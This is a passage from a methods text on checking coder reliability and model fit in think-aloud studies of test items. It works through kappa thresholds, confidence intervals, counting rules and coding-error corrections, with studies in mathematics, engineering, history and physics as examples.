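The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 article on statistical methods by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the article's example, in which two neurologists diagnosed patients with multiple sclerosis. Others then adapted the scale. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints it beside a version by Douglas Altman, who kept most of the boundaries but changed "substantial" to "good" and "almost perfect" to "very good".

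Krippendorff's stricter thresholds come from content analysis, where researchers draw conclusions directly from coded texts. In 1980 he suggested relying on values above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. According to Artstein and Poesio, he proposed the lower limit very cautiously, but it became a standard in computational linguistics after Jean Carletta recommended it in 1996. Krippendorff later called even 0.80 a rather low standard.

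Van Someren and colleagues say that it is hard to know when kappa is high enough, but offer 0.70 as a general rule. *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* repeats a scale on which anything above 0.75 is excellent and 0.60 to 0.75 is good. For verbal analysis, Michelene Chi's figure is 80% agreement, a plain percentage with no fixed equivalent in kappa. With two codes, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 if both coders use each code half the time, but −0.11 if both use one of the codes 90% of the time.

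The corrected example with 98 segments gets a different verdict from each standard:

| Standard | Verdict on a kappa of 0.67 and 79.6% agreement |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Substantial |
| *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* | Good |
| Krippendorff | At the lower limit for tentative conclusions |
| Van Someren and colleagues | Improve the scheme |
| Chi | Just short of 80% |

None of these authors derived a threshold from the harm miscoding would do. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art." A test developer could instead base the threshold on how much miscoding the intended conclusion can tolerate. If 90% of students appear to solve the equation by algebra, a moderate amount of miscoding would probably not change that conclusion. If the claim is that one class used algebra slightly more often than another, the same amount could create or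 hide the whole difference. The developer should choose the threshold, and the coefficient it applies to, before the coders start. A threshold meant for kappa should not be used for AC1, which can be close to 1 when kappa is close to zero.

### Agreement on each code

An overall kappa can hide a code that coders use unreliably. To check a single code, the researcher treats all the others as "not this code" and calculates kappa for the resulting two-by-two table. The example with 98 segments gives:

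| Code | Uses by coder 1 | Uses by coder 2 | Both | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6 | 96% | 0.73 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 48 | 86% | 0.71 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 17 | 84% | 0.58 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 5 | 97% | 0.75 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 2 | 97% | 0.56 |

Coder 2 used E five times, and coder 1 agreed on only two of them. Judged by percentage agreement, E still looks as reliable as D and much more reliable than B, because nearly all of the agreement on E comes from segments that neither coder would have considered for it.

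Of the 20 disagreements, 13 are between B and C. In 11 of those, coder 1 chose B and coder 2 chose C, so coder 2 probably understood C more broadly. The researcher should start by rewriting these two definitions. In all three disagreements between D and E, coder 1 chose D and coder 2 chose E, so those definitions are worth checking too.

How much this matters depends on which codes support the claim. If C were Divide in the equation item, a kappa of 0.58 would be a serious problem for a developer who wanted to show that students divide by three, even if the scheme as a whole had a higher kappa. But a low kappa for Outside would do little harm unless coders were assigning that code to real solution steps.

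### Confidence intervals

A kappa from 98 segments is an estimate, and another 98 segments would give a somewhat different value. Some studies test whether kappa is significantly above zero, but Artstein and Poesio point out that being better than chance is not enough to make coding reliable. They recommend a confidence interval instead. For a large sample of independent segments, the standard error of Cohen's kappa is approximately

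SE = √(Aₒ(1 − Aₒ)/N) / (1 − Aₑ)

where N is the number of segments. In the example this is 0.041/0.613 = 0.066, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.54 to 0.80. Kappa could therefore easily be on either side of 0.70. The addition error changed the verdict, but 98 segments were too few to settle the matter anyway.

Even this interval is probably too narrow if the segments come from only a few people. Someone who mumbles, leaves sentences unfinished or switches between methods will be hard to code throughout, so several disagreements may have the same cause. Suppose 20 students produce 10 segments each. The coders agree on all 10 segments for half of the students and on 6 out of 10 for the others, so overall agreement is 80%. The interval is 74% to 86% if the 200 segments are treated as independent, but 71% to 89% if the 20 students are treated as the independent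 units. In this example, the 200 segments carry about as much information as 80 independent ones.

Bootstrapping takes this into account if the researcher resamples whole protocols rather than segments:

1. Draw 20 protocols at random from the 20 that both coders labelled, returning each one before drawing the next. Some protocols will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Put all the segments from the drawn protocols together, along with both coders' codes, and calculate kappa.
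3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Put the kappas in order and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest give the 95% interval.

The same procedure works for alpha, AC1 or the kappa of a single code. It requires a reasonable number of protocols, because three or four students provide too little variety to resample, however much each of them said. The interval covers only the uncertainty about the students, not how much kappa would change with different coders, which is one reason to use more than two coders.

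### How many segments to code twice

Researchers often have a second coder label 20% or 25% of the material. The precision of the agreement estimate depends mainly on how many segments and people that sample contains, so the percentage is a poor guide. For example, 20% may be plenty when there are 2,000 segments, but it gives only 20 segments when there are 100.

If agreement is similar to that in the 98-segment example, an interval of plus or minus 0.10 requires about 170 independent segments, and one of plus or minus 0.05 requires about 660. At eight segments per student, that is roughly 21 and 83 students, or more if some students are much harder to code than others. In a small study, it is usually best for both coders to label everything.

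Rare codes further increase the number of segments needed. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's advice that every code should occur often enough for coders to agree on it by chance at least five times. If both coders apply a code to a share p of N segments, they will agree on it by chance about Np² times, so N should be at least 5/p². A code that makes up a quarter of the material therefore needs 80 segments, one that makes up a tenth needs 500, and one that makes up a twentieth needs 2,000. In the 98 segments, only B and C meet the requirement. Coders would agree on E by chance about 0.1 times (2 × 5/98).

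Few think-aloud studies can double-code 2,000 segments. A researcher can instead double-code extra protocols that seem likely to contain the rare code, such as those of students who wrote "15 ÷ 3" on their worksheets. The researcher should report kappa for this enriched sample separately, because kappa depends on how common a code is, and the code is more common there than in the whole study. The rest of the double-coded sample should be representative. Van Someren and colleagues warn that reliability can vary between protocols and within them, so double-coding only the first few transcripts, or only the tidy ones, could give a misleading figure.

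### Agreement on segments and reliability of totals

Researchers often add up a person's codes and analyse only the totals, such as how many times each student tried an answer option. Totals can be much more reliable than the individual codes. *Analysis of Meaning Construction*, the coding manual in Judith Langer and Arthur Applebee's *How Writing Shapes Thinking*, covers think-aloud comments by people reading or writing. It has 13 codes for reasoning operations, including questions, hypotheses and evaluations. Agreement on single comments averaged 0.84, while the reliability of each protocol's totals averaged 0.97.

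Totals score higher partly because mistakes cancel out. If a coder misses one hypothesis and wrongly marks another elsewhere in the protocol, the total is still right. The two figures also measure different things. Agreement on comments measures whether coders gave the same comment the same code, while the reliability of totals measures whether the differences between participants are large compared with the differences between coders.

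The usual measure for totals is the intraclass correlation. One simple version for two coders is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

where B reflects how much people's averages differ and W reflects how much the coders differ about the same person. To get B, average the two coders' totals for each person, calculate the variance of these averages and multiply it by 2. To get W, square the difference between the coders for each person, halve it, and average the results.

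Suppose coder 1 counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 attempts by five students, and coder 2 counts 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. B is 18.25, W is 0.2, and the ICC is 0.98. Now suppose the students are more alike, so coder 1 counts 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 attempts and coder 2 counts 4, 4, 3, 4 and 5. The coders differ by as much as before, but B falls to 0.75 and the ICC to 0.58. A high ICC from a mixed group of students may therefore not hold for a more uniform class.

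An ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for the ICC because it ignores constant differences between coders. If coder 2 always counted two more attempts than coder 1, the correlation would be 1, but the ICC would be 0.82 with coder 1's original counts. That two-attempt difference matters if the developer wants to report how many attempts students made, but not if the only question is which students made more.

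High reliability for totals is enough to support a claim that some students try more options than others, but not a claim about how a particular student reached the answer. Two coders may have the same total because each found one Divide in a protocol, but one may have placed it before the student tried any options and the other after the student had already found 5. They would then disagree about whether the student solved the equation by algebra, and only comparing their codes segment by segment would reveal the disagreement.

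## Judging from the codes whether an item was solved as intended

Once the codes are reliable enough, the researcher compares each coded protocol with the model. Van Someren and colleagues go through the segments in order, ask whether the model could have produced each one at that point, and count the deviations. The solver may do something the model does not contain, skip a step it predicts, or take the predicted steps in a different order.

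The invented protocol deviates from the algebraic route in all these ways. Segmenting it by grammar gives the sequence Read, Subtract, Subtract, two uncoded segments, Reject, Accept and Answer. One of the uncoded segments matches no step in the model, Divide never appears, and Reject comes straight after the algebra.

### Unpredicted and missing steps

When someone takes a step the model did not predict, Van Someren and colleagues think it is usually more useful to ask how much of the behaviour the model covers than to conclude that the model is false. They give more weight to an unpredicted step when several people take it. In the exploratory phase of his study, Ronald Hamel found that architects commented on how the building should look, which his model had not allowed for.

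A missing step counts against the model only if the verbalization theory cannot explain why it was not spoken. Van Someren and colleagues illustrate this with Wouter Jansweijer's study of thermodynamics problems, in which an advanced student calculated the new volume of a compressed gas. The model accounted for all 70 segments of the protocol, but only 11 of the 16 steps it predicted appeared, if making a sketch counts as one step. Van Someren and colleagues attribute two of the five missing steps to automatic thinking, such as choosing the gas in the container as the thing to analyse. They count the other three against the model, including the failure to check that the chosen law applied.

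A researcher should therefore report both the share of segments that the model explains and the share of predicted steps that appear. The share of segments explained can also vary a lot between protocols. When one advanced student solved a series of problems, 17% of the statements matched nothing in Jansweijer's model, and many of these were remarks that a problem was standard.

A researcher can explain almost any missing step after the fact as automatic thinking, so before reading the protocols, they should mark the steps that a solver may leave unspoken.

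### Hamel's transitions and the fit expected by chance

Hamel tested the order of the steps by counting transitions from one step to the next. His model allowed 2,818 of the 2,829 transitions in his 12 protocols, or 99.6%. This figure is strong evidence for the model only if the model rules out a large share of the transitions that could have occurred, because a model that allowed any step to follow any other would score 100% on every protocol.

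Van Someren and colleagues acknowledge that permissive models predict less, but give no correction for it. The formula for kappa can be adapted:

corrected fit = (Fₒ − Fₑ) / (1 − Fₑ)

where Fₒ is the observed share of allowed transitions and Fₑ is the share expected if the same steps came in random order. Fₑ for Hamel's model would depend on its rules and on how often each code occurred. The table shows what his 11 violations would mean for three possible values:

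| Fₑ | Violations expected by chance | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,415 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 141 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 28 | 0.61 |

To estimate Fₑ, the researcher can shuffle the codes within each protocol many times and count the allowed transitions. For the invented protocol, which is short, Fₑ can be worked out by hand. The protocol runs Read, Subtract, Reject, Accept, Answer once the two Subtract segments are merged and the uncoded segments are left out. Three of its four transitions fit a model with one route for algebra and another for trying the options, so Fₒ is 0.75. The five codes can form 20 ordered pairs, and the model allows five of them: Read can lead to Subtract, Reject or Accept, Reject can lead to Accept, and Accept can lead to Answer. Fₑ is therefore 0.25, and the corrected fit is 0.67.

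This baseline is too easy to beat, because nobody answers an item before reading it. If Read stays first and Answer last, the other three codes can come in six orders. Together these orders contain 24 transitions, and the model allows 10 of them, so Fₑ rises to 0.42 and the corrected fit falls to 0.57.

A weakness of the correction is that a protocol with no violations gets a corrected fit of 1 however permissive the model is, unless the model allows everything. Suppose the developer lets solvers switch between algebra and trying options in either direction. The invented protocol then fits perfectly, but two of the six possible orders would, so a perfect fit would occur by chance one time in three. The researcher should also report this probability.

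Repeated codes can also inflate the fit. In the 13 water-tub segments from Hamel's study, 10 of the 12 transitions go from a code to itself. Almost any model allows such repeats, so it is better to count only the transitions between episodes. Even then, each transition covers only two neighbouring steps, so a protocol that stopped after Subtract would contain no forbidden transition, although the solver never finished. Some of Hamel's codes also depended on neighbouring lines, so his coders may have assigned them using the order that he wanted to test.

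A more demanding test is to predict which people the model will not fit, because a model that fitted everyone would fail it. Jansweijer expected his model to describe advanced students better than novices, and it did. The novices spent less time analysing the problem, and spread that analysis through the rest of their work instead of doing it at the start. The comparison involved only two novices and four advanced students.

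### A rule for the equation item

A test developer needs a decision rule to judge whether a particular student solved the item by algebra, because a good overall fit is not enough to establish this. Under one possible rule, the item counts as solved by algebra if the protocol contains Subtract followed by Divide and the solver tests no number before dividing. Testing 5 afterwards is just a check and does not affect the verdict.

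The rule is too strict for a student who divides silently and says "three x is fifteen, so it's five". A second version allows Divide to be missing if Answer comes directly after Subtract. A third version accepts any protocol that contains some algebra.

| Protocol | Division must be voiced | Division may be silent | Any algebra counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, Subtract, Divide, Answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
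| Read, Subtract, Answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read, Subtract, Reject, Accept, Answer | No | No | Yes |
| Read, Answer | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The version that allows silent division is probably the best of the three. The most lenient version would credit the invented protocol, in the third row, even though the solver found the answer by trying 4 and 5 in the original equation and the subtraction contributed nothing.

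A small change to the protocol would make the item much harder to judge. If the solver had reached 3x = 15 and continued, "three fours are twelve, no, three fives, yes, five," the codes would still be Reject and Accept, so under the preferred rule the item would not count as solved as intended. But this solver used the result of the subtraction, and many people divide by running through the times table. The developer has to decide whether that counts as undoing the multiplication, which depends on what the test is meant to measure.

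It is therefore better to give mixed protocols their own category than to force them into one of the routes. Suppose that, of 20 students who answered correctly, 12 used algebra, 3 tried the options, 3 mixed the two and 2 said too little to tell. The share who used algebra is then between 60% and 85%, so the developer can say that most of them used algebra, but not that 80% did.

### Stages of engineering design

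The choice of rule had a large effect in a study of a test for American middle school students. In *Developing an Engineering Design Process Assessment Using Think-Aloud Interviews*, Alemdar, Lingle and colleagues examined 18 multiple-choice items about the stages of engineering design, such as defining the problem, building a prototype and testing it. They interviewed 44 students, who each thought aloud on three items and then answered questions about their reasoning. Each item came up in four to nine interviews.

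Four researchers coded the transcripts. After the first round, they added a code for engineering reasoning that did not clearly belong to any stage. In the second round, they recorded whether each code appeared at all in a student's interview about an item. They met to refine the definitions, but the article does not report a figure for their agreement.

Alemdar and colleagues concluded that the items generally elicited the intended skills. Their counts support this much better for engineering reasoning in general than for the particular stages. On five items, no interview showed any of the specific stages the item was written for. (The count is also zero for a sixth item, but the article lists the same stage among that item's unintended skills, so this is probably a slip.) One item was meant to make students define a problem, but all seven evaluated a design concept instead. Another item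 was written for defining and understanding the problem. Neither stage appeared in any of its eight interviews, but seven contained general engineering reasoning.

That last item worked as intended in seven cases out of eight if any engineering reasoning counts, but in none if the student has to show the intended stage. The looser rule may be good enough for a test that reports a single score for understanding design, but it cannot support separate scores for each stage. It also allows some weak evidence. The researchers coded "Because engineers have to figure something out, like figure out how to improve stuff" as general engineering reasoning.

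The interviews were still useful for repairing items. Students interpreted the scenario in one item inconsistently, and the researchers found that the scenario said "requirements" where the answer options said "criteria". They could fix this mismatch without deciding how many students had reasoned as intended.

### Matching whole solutions to experts' models

A researcher can also skip the separate steps and match each whole solution to a model. Wang (2011), in *Evaluating the Consistency of Verbal Reports and the Use of Cognitive Models*, did this with 15 multiple-choice items from a provincial mathematics examination in Alberta. For each item, two test developers each drew one flowchart of how a moderately able student would solve it and another for a highly able student, which made four models per item. The 71 students thought aloud on each item and then described from memory how they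 had solved it. Two raters assigned every report to one of the four models or to "no model". On three training interviews they reached a kappa of 0.81, which rose to 1.0 after they discussed their disagreements.

The "no model" category is the weak point because it combined students who guessed, students who had no idea how to proceed, and students who solved the item correctly by a method that neither developer had thought of. On the last item, 31 of the 69 students with usable recordings matched no model in either report. Many of them may have been lost, since 52 of the 69 got the item wrong, so the mismatch does not necessarily mean that the experts misjudged how students would solve it. A developer should examine the correct answers in this category separately, because a correct answer by an unexpected method is much more informative about the item.

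In Wang's study, agreement between the two reports also depended on the matching rule. On the last item, 58% of students were consistent if both reports had to fall into the same category. That figure includes students for whom neither report matched a model, and only 9 of the 40 consistent students matched the same model both times. When both reports had to match models of the same ability level, 14% were consistent.

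The experiment also varied whether interviewers introduced themselves as experts in mathematics, as non-experts, or without mentioning the subject. Neither the introduction nor the difficulty of the items made a significant difference to the consistency of the reports under any of four matching rules. Wang's interviews were part of a larger experiment by Jacqueline Leighton, who found that students may answer less accurately when they believe the interviewer is an expert, and that reports may be less consistent on items that are too easy or too hard. The results on difficulty may differ because the two analyses defined consistency differently. The effect on accuracy matters more to a test developer, because a student who makes a mistake in front of a supposed expert might not make it in an examination. Interviewers can reduce this risk by not presenting themselves as experts.

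### Historical thinking

Historical thinking is harder to recognise in a transcript than algebra. It includes considering who wrote a document and why, and treating the document as a trace of its time instead of a plain statement of fact. Ercikan and colleagues examined a test of historical thinking by having 35 Canadian students in grade 11 think aloud on 11 tasks. Two coders coded each task independently and then agreed on a final code. One set of codes recorded whether the student understood the question, and the other recorded signs of historical thinking, such as comments on a source's author or comparisons between documents.

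The coders agreed much more about understanding than about historical thinking, which the test was supposed to measure. Agreement on the understanding codes was between 80% and 100%, except for understanding of the question on two tasks, where it was 68% and 54%. For historical thinking it was mostly between 60% and 70%, and in a few cases only 30% to 40%. Agreement tended to be lowest on the codes that needed the most interpretation.

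Ercikan and colleagues used the codes as evidence in three steps. They counted how many students showed each sign of historical thinking, then how many showed at least one relevant sign, and finally checked whether those students scored higher. The share with at least one sign was lowest, at 32%, on a multiple-choice task that students could answer just by understanding a short excerpt. It was highest, at 100%, on a task that told students to explain why two people described Ukrainian prisoners differently. Every student compared the documents, as instructed, so the comparison code could not be used to distinguish good historical thinkers from poor ones.

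The comparison with scores is therefore the most informative step. Most differences were in the expected direction, but only six of the 36 comparisons were significant according to the text (eight according to the accompanying table), and about two would be expected by chance. Some of the significant differences also rest on very few people. On one task, for example, only two of the 35 students (6%) mentioned the distance in time between the events and the present.

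Unreliable coding makes such differences harder to find. Suppose half the students think historically and average 3 points on a task, while the others average 1. Two coders who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of students. Only 80% of the students whom one coder credits with historical thinking really showed it, so this group averages 2.6 points. The remaining students average 1.4, so the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. Ercikan and colleagues call their statistic kappa but print it as a percentage, so it could be read as either kappa or simple agreement. A kappa of 0.68 would mean that each coder was right about 91% of the time, and the difference would shrink only to about 1.65. The codes that the coders settled on after discussion may be more accurate than either coder's own, but the agreement figures do not measure that.

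The instructions may have had the opposite effect and made the test look better. Students were asked to interpret each question in their own words and to say how they had come up with their answers, both of which are Level 3 requests.

Other research on history items reached a much less favourable conclusion. *Cognitive Validity* (2017) reports think-aloud interviews with 27 accomplished high school students, who answered multiple-choice items from the grade 12 US history exam of the National Assessment of Educational Progress. *Assessments of historical thinking*, a dissertation that also examined items from this exam, found that the items prompted irrelevant processes instead of the historical thinking they were designed to measure. When accomplished students do not use the intended process, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, so the items themselves may be at fault.

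Developers cannot solve the reliability problem just by choosing codes that are easier to apply. Two coders can easily agree that a student mentioned the date of a letter, but the student may have read the date aloud without considering how it affects what the letter can prove. A code for whether the student considered this would be closer to historical thinking, but the coders would have to infer it from whatever else the student said. If they cannot agree, the developer can claim that the task made students notice the source, but not that it made them think historically about it.

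## How choices of unit, scheme and coder change the result

Choices such as the size of the unit or the way of counting can change a result even when the coders make no mistakes.

### Worked examples in physics, counted three ways

Chi, Bassok and colleagues, in *Self-Explanations*, had eight students with no college physics study a textbook chapter on Newton's laws, including three worked examples. The students then thought aloud while solving problems, 12 of which were modelled on the examples. The researchers compared the four more successful solvers with the four less successful ones, and counted their use of the examples in units of different sizes:

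| Unit | What the researchers counted | Stronger solvers | Weaker solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | Problems, out of 12, on which students used an example | 9 | 10 |
| Episode | Times they turned to an example, per problem | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Line | Lines they read each time they reread an example | 1.6 | 13.0 |

The counts of episodes and lines cover only the first problem based on each example.

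Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that strong and weak students depend on examples about equally. By episode, the weaker solvers turned to them more than twice as often, although with eight students this difference fell short of the usual standard for significance. By line, they read about eight times as much on each visit. They also reread more often, 4.1 times per problem compared with 0.6, so they got through roughly 53 lines of example per problem while the stronger solvers read about one. (These totals are rough because they multiply averages.)

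Chi and colleagues also sorted the episodes by whether students reread the example, copied something from it, such as an equation, or checked a detail against it. Rereading accounts for 3.5 of the 3.9 extra episodes among the weaker solvers. On their first problem, all the weaker solvers started from the first line of the example, and their stated goals were usually vague, such as "what do they do?" The stronger solvers usually went straight to an equation or a diagram of the forces, with a specific question in mind. Chi and Bassok (1988), in *Learning From Examples Via Self-Explanations*, conclude that the weaker solvers were looking for a solution to copy, while the stronger ones already had a plan and used the example as a reference.

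A student could also reread 13 lines to understand them properly this time. To check for this, the researchers counted the explanations students gave while looking at the example. The weaker solvers gave fewer than three per problem, far fewer than the stronger solvers gave when they first studied the examples. The weaker solvers were therefore more likely looking for something to copy, though this conclusion is based on four people.

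The rows of the table don't contradict each other, because they measure different things: whether students used examples, how often, and how. A developer with the equation item would face the same choice. If the unit is the whole solution and the code is "tested an option", a student who solves the equation by algebra and then checks that 5 works gets the same code as one who tests all four options.

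### Scoring students against the right answer or reconstructing their own

A coding scheme can record how much of the correct answer a student has, or it can be used to infer what the student believes from what the student says. In the study where one explanation could count as one inference or three, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues also needed to describe how students pictured the circulation of the blood. In the correct picture, the heart sends blood around two loops, first to the lungs and back, then to the body and back.

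Before reading the text, one student said that arteries carry clean blood from the heart to the body, and that veins bring the used blood back to the heart, which cleans it and replenishes its oxygen. She also said the blood passes through four chambers of the heart in turn. The most accurate model in the researchers' scheme has ten requirements, and she meets about four of them: blood stays in vessels, the heart pumps it to the body, it comes back, and the heart has four chambers. By that standard her knowledge has many gaps, the largest being that she leaves out the lungs.

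Her statements are consistent with each other, though. They describe a single loop in which the heart does the work of the lungs, so she sees nothing missing. Another student also described a single loop, but thought the lungs deliver air to the heart and the blood picks up oxygen there. This student could also score four out of ten, with credit for the role of the lungs instead of the four chambers. A teacher with only the scores would probably give both students the same missing facts. The reconstructed models show that the first student has to give up the idea that the heart cleans the blood, while the second has to learn that blood travels to the lungs.

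The researchers reconstructed the models from the parts of the tests in which students explained terms and traced the path of the blood. They left out the direct questions because these might have changed the students' ideas. They drew each connection a student mentioned and added detail as they read on. This gave six types of model, ranging from one in which blood never returns to the heart to the full double loop. Because the drawings were partly subjective, they then listed the features each type requires and used the list to classify every student again.

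A researcher who reconstructs a student's mental model may make the student's ideas seem more coherent than they are. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a student's statements sometimes conflicted and that they had to integrate them into one drawing. The same problem is central to a dispute over how students think about force. Ioannides and Vosniadou had found that students hold a few coherent meanings of the word "force". diSessa (2004) and two co-authors partly repeated the study and found much reasoning that fitted none of those meanings. They concluded that students' ideas are neither chaotic nor strongly systematic. They interviewed different students, so coding alone may not explain the conflict. Still, researchers who reconstruct models should report how many of a student's statements each model leaves out or contradicts, since a model that ignores a third of them is much less convincing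 than one that covers nearly all.

The circulation study also shows how much a result can depend on where one category ends and the next begins. The researchers prompted some students to explain the text to themselves, while others just read it twice. After reading, 8 of the 14 prompted students (57%) had the full model, compared with 2 of the 9 unprompted students (22%) who had not started with it. But the full model requires details such as the wall that keeps blood in the two halves of the heart apart, and students got credit only for what they mentioned. The next model down has both loops without those details. If either model counts as understanding the double loop, the figures are 10 of 14 (71%) and 6 of 9 (67%), and the advantage of prompting almost disappears.

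Both standards are reasonable. Prompting may have helped students with the details of the heart but not with the overall route, or it may have made them more likely to mention those details. With so few students, even the larger difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.2). The researchers' case for prompting also relies on test scores, which the choice of standard does not affect.

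### Counts, shares and presence per person

Once the codes are fixed, the researcher still has to decide how to add them up. Chi and colleagues ranked the prompted students by how many inferences they made, and compared four students near the top with four near the bottom. Their figures allow the same comparison under several counting rules:

| Counting rule | High explainers | Low explainers | Ratio |
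|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences per student, coarse units | 87 | 29 | 3.0 |
| Inferences per student, fine units | 117 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Inferences as a share of everything said, fine units | 18% | 14% | 1.3 |
| Students who made at least one inference | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |

Under every rule, the high explainers made at least as many inferences as the low explainers, but the difference ranges from threefold to none. The researchers chose the groups by the coarse count, which guaranteed a large difference in the top row and may partly explain why the differences in the other rows are smaller.

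The high explainers also talked more, producing an average of 650 propositions compared with the low explainers' 439. If they had made inferences at the low explainers' rate, they would have made about 89, compared with the low explainers' 60. So about half of the gap of 57 in the fine count comes from talking more, and the other half from making more inferences per proposition.

Whether shares are fairer than raw counts depends on why some students talk more than others. If they repeat themselves or chat about the room, coders have more to count without any sign of more thinking, and a share partly corrects for this. If they talk longer because they are working more things out, dividing by the amount of talk removes some of the difference the researcher wants to measure. Shares also depend on one another. A student who makes four attempts at the equation item and then complains about the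 recording has a lower share of attempts than one who makes four and stops, although both tried the options equally often.

Talkative people also have an advantage when the coder records only whether a code appears at all. Suppose each segment has a 5% chance of containing a certain kind of remark. Someone who produces 10 segments has a 40% chance of making the remark at least once, and someone who produces 40 has an 87% chance. Recording presence is also useless for comparing people when everyone gets the code, as in the bottom row of the table.

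The best denominator is often the number of opportunities a student has. Chi's physics study counted episodes per problem, a measure that does not change if a student chats between steps. For the equation item, a developer could give each student ten similar equations and report the number on which the student tried the options.

The researcher also has to decide whether to pool segments across students. Suppose one student has 8 attempts in 40 segments (20%) and another has 4 in 10 (40%). Pooling gives 12 out of 50, or 24%, while averaging the two students' percentages gives 30%. The pooled figure describes the talk as a whole and mostly reflects the student who talked more, so a claim about students should use the average.

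### What coding errors do to a comparison

Coders sometimes miss a step that is there or see one that isn't. The hit rate is the share of true cases that they find, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other cases to which they wrongly give the code. Together, these determine the share they will report:

observed share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 20 of the 100 students in a class tried the answer options. Coders with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would find 16 of them and wrongly include 4 of the other 80. They would report the correct figure of 20%, but only because the 4 misses and 4 false alarms cancel. A fifth of the students they named would not have tried the options. In a class where 40 students tried the options, the same coders would find 32, wrongly include 3, and report 35%.

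| True share | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 35% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 28% |

When the error rates are the same in both classes, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that is 20 × 0.75, or 15 points. Equal error rates therefore shrink a real difference but cannot create a difference where none exists.

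Unequal error rates can create a false difference between classes. Suppose the teacher of a third class has taught students to check their answers aloud, and coders mistake some of these checks for attempts to find the answer. The false-alarm rate in that class is 0.15, as in the bottom row. Twenty of its 100 students tried the options, as in the first class, but coders report that 28 did. A developer would see an 8-percentage-point difference where there is none. Coding more transcripts would not remove this difference, and would make it more likely to be statistically significant.

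If the researcher knows the error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true share:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected share is (0.35 − 0.05)/0.75 = 40% for the second class and (0.28 − 0.15)/0.65 = 20% for the third. The correction needs each group's own rates. If the researcher assumed an average false-alarm rate of 0.10 for both the first and third classes, the corrected shares would be 14% and 26%, and the false difference would grow from 8 points to 11.

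Estimating the hit and false-alarm rates requires a sample of cases whose true codes the researcher can establish more reliably, for example by having specialists study the recording together with the student's written work. Kappa cannot replace this sample, because two coders may make the same mistake about the same students. The sample also has to be fairly large. If 20 students in it really tried the options and the coders found 16 of them, the hit rate is 0.80, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. An observed share of 35% could then mean a true share between 34% and 57%, even if the false-alarm rate is known exactly. The correction can also give an impossible result. For example, an observed share of 3% with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 gives a negative true share, which suggests that the code is very rare, that the estimated false-alarm rate is too high, or both.

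Even when a correction would be too uncertain to report, the formula can show how large the coding errors would have to be to erase a difference between two classes. With a hit rate of 0.80, a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates could erase a difference of 8 points between the classes, but not one of 30 points.

### Codes as claims about the data

In most published studies, researchers treat the final codes as if they contained no errors. They illustrate the scheme with a few short quotations, report the agreement between coders, say that discussion settled the disagreements, and run statistics on the totals. Hammer and Berland, in *Confusing claims for data*, object that this treats the codes as data when they are claims about the data (the recordings and transcripts).

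Coding has been compared with climate research, in which scientists average the readings of neighbouring weather stations before analysing them. Anyone who applied the same rule to the same readings would get the same averages, so little is lost by treating the averages as the data. Coders have to use judgement, so another team could reach different codes from the same transcript.

Hammer and Berland accept that recordings also involve judgement, because somebody decided where to point the camera and what to keep. The original event is gone, so nobody can compare the recording with it. But they argue that researchers should support their codes with evidence, because anyone who has the recording can compare the codes with it.

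Coders can agree on codes that misrepresent the data. If they had to label an oval as either a circle or a square, they would reliably choose circle, and they would be wrong. In Berland's own work, coders agreed on 75% to 85% of the codes for a set of student discussions, and the totals pointed to an interesting finding, but she could not see it in the videos and transcripts. She decided that the scheme did not represent the data, although many journals would have accepted that level of agreement.

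Hammer and Berland also argue that if coders disagree about, for example, 15% of the segments, some of the other 85% were probably close calls that happened to go the same way. If we assume that coders facing a close call pick one of two codes at random, they will agree about half the time, so 15% disagreement implies that about 30% of the segments were close calls.

Disagreements can also lead to findings. Berland and Brian Reiser tried to code evidence and inference separately in students' written explanations, but often could not tell the two apart. They changed the scheme to record whether a student had kept evidence and inference distinct. Explanations that kept them distinct were more likely to contain persuasive statements, which suggested that trying to persuade a reader helps students separate the two. Berland and Reiser would have missed this if they had instead argued over each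 sentence until they agreed.

Hammer and Berland propose that authors should:

- explain how they made and selected the recordings, and why these can answer the research question;
- print enough of the transcripts for readers to try the scheme themselves, a standard they take from Alan Schoenfeld;
- include borderline cases and cases on which the coders disagreed, and explain how they reached agreement;
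- estimate how much the totals could change if someone else analysed the same data, and take this into account in the conclusions.

Hammer and Berland accept that journals have no room for the evidence behind each of thousands of codes. They do not oppose counting, but they ask authors to justify the totals rather than every code, and suggest putting more of the data in online supplements. Coding errors cancel in a comparison between groups only if they are about equally common in each, so researchers cannot assume that individual errors hardly matter. Researchers can check how the errors are distributed, but readers need more than one overall agreement figure to do so. Privacy is a better reason to withhold data, because students may not want their voices online, but authors can usually publish anonymised transcripts along with both coders' original codes.

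### Fixing the choices and then varying them

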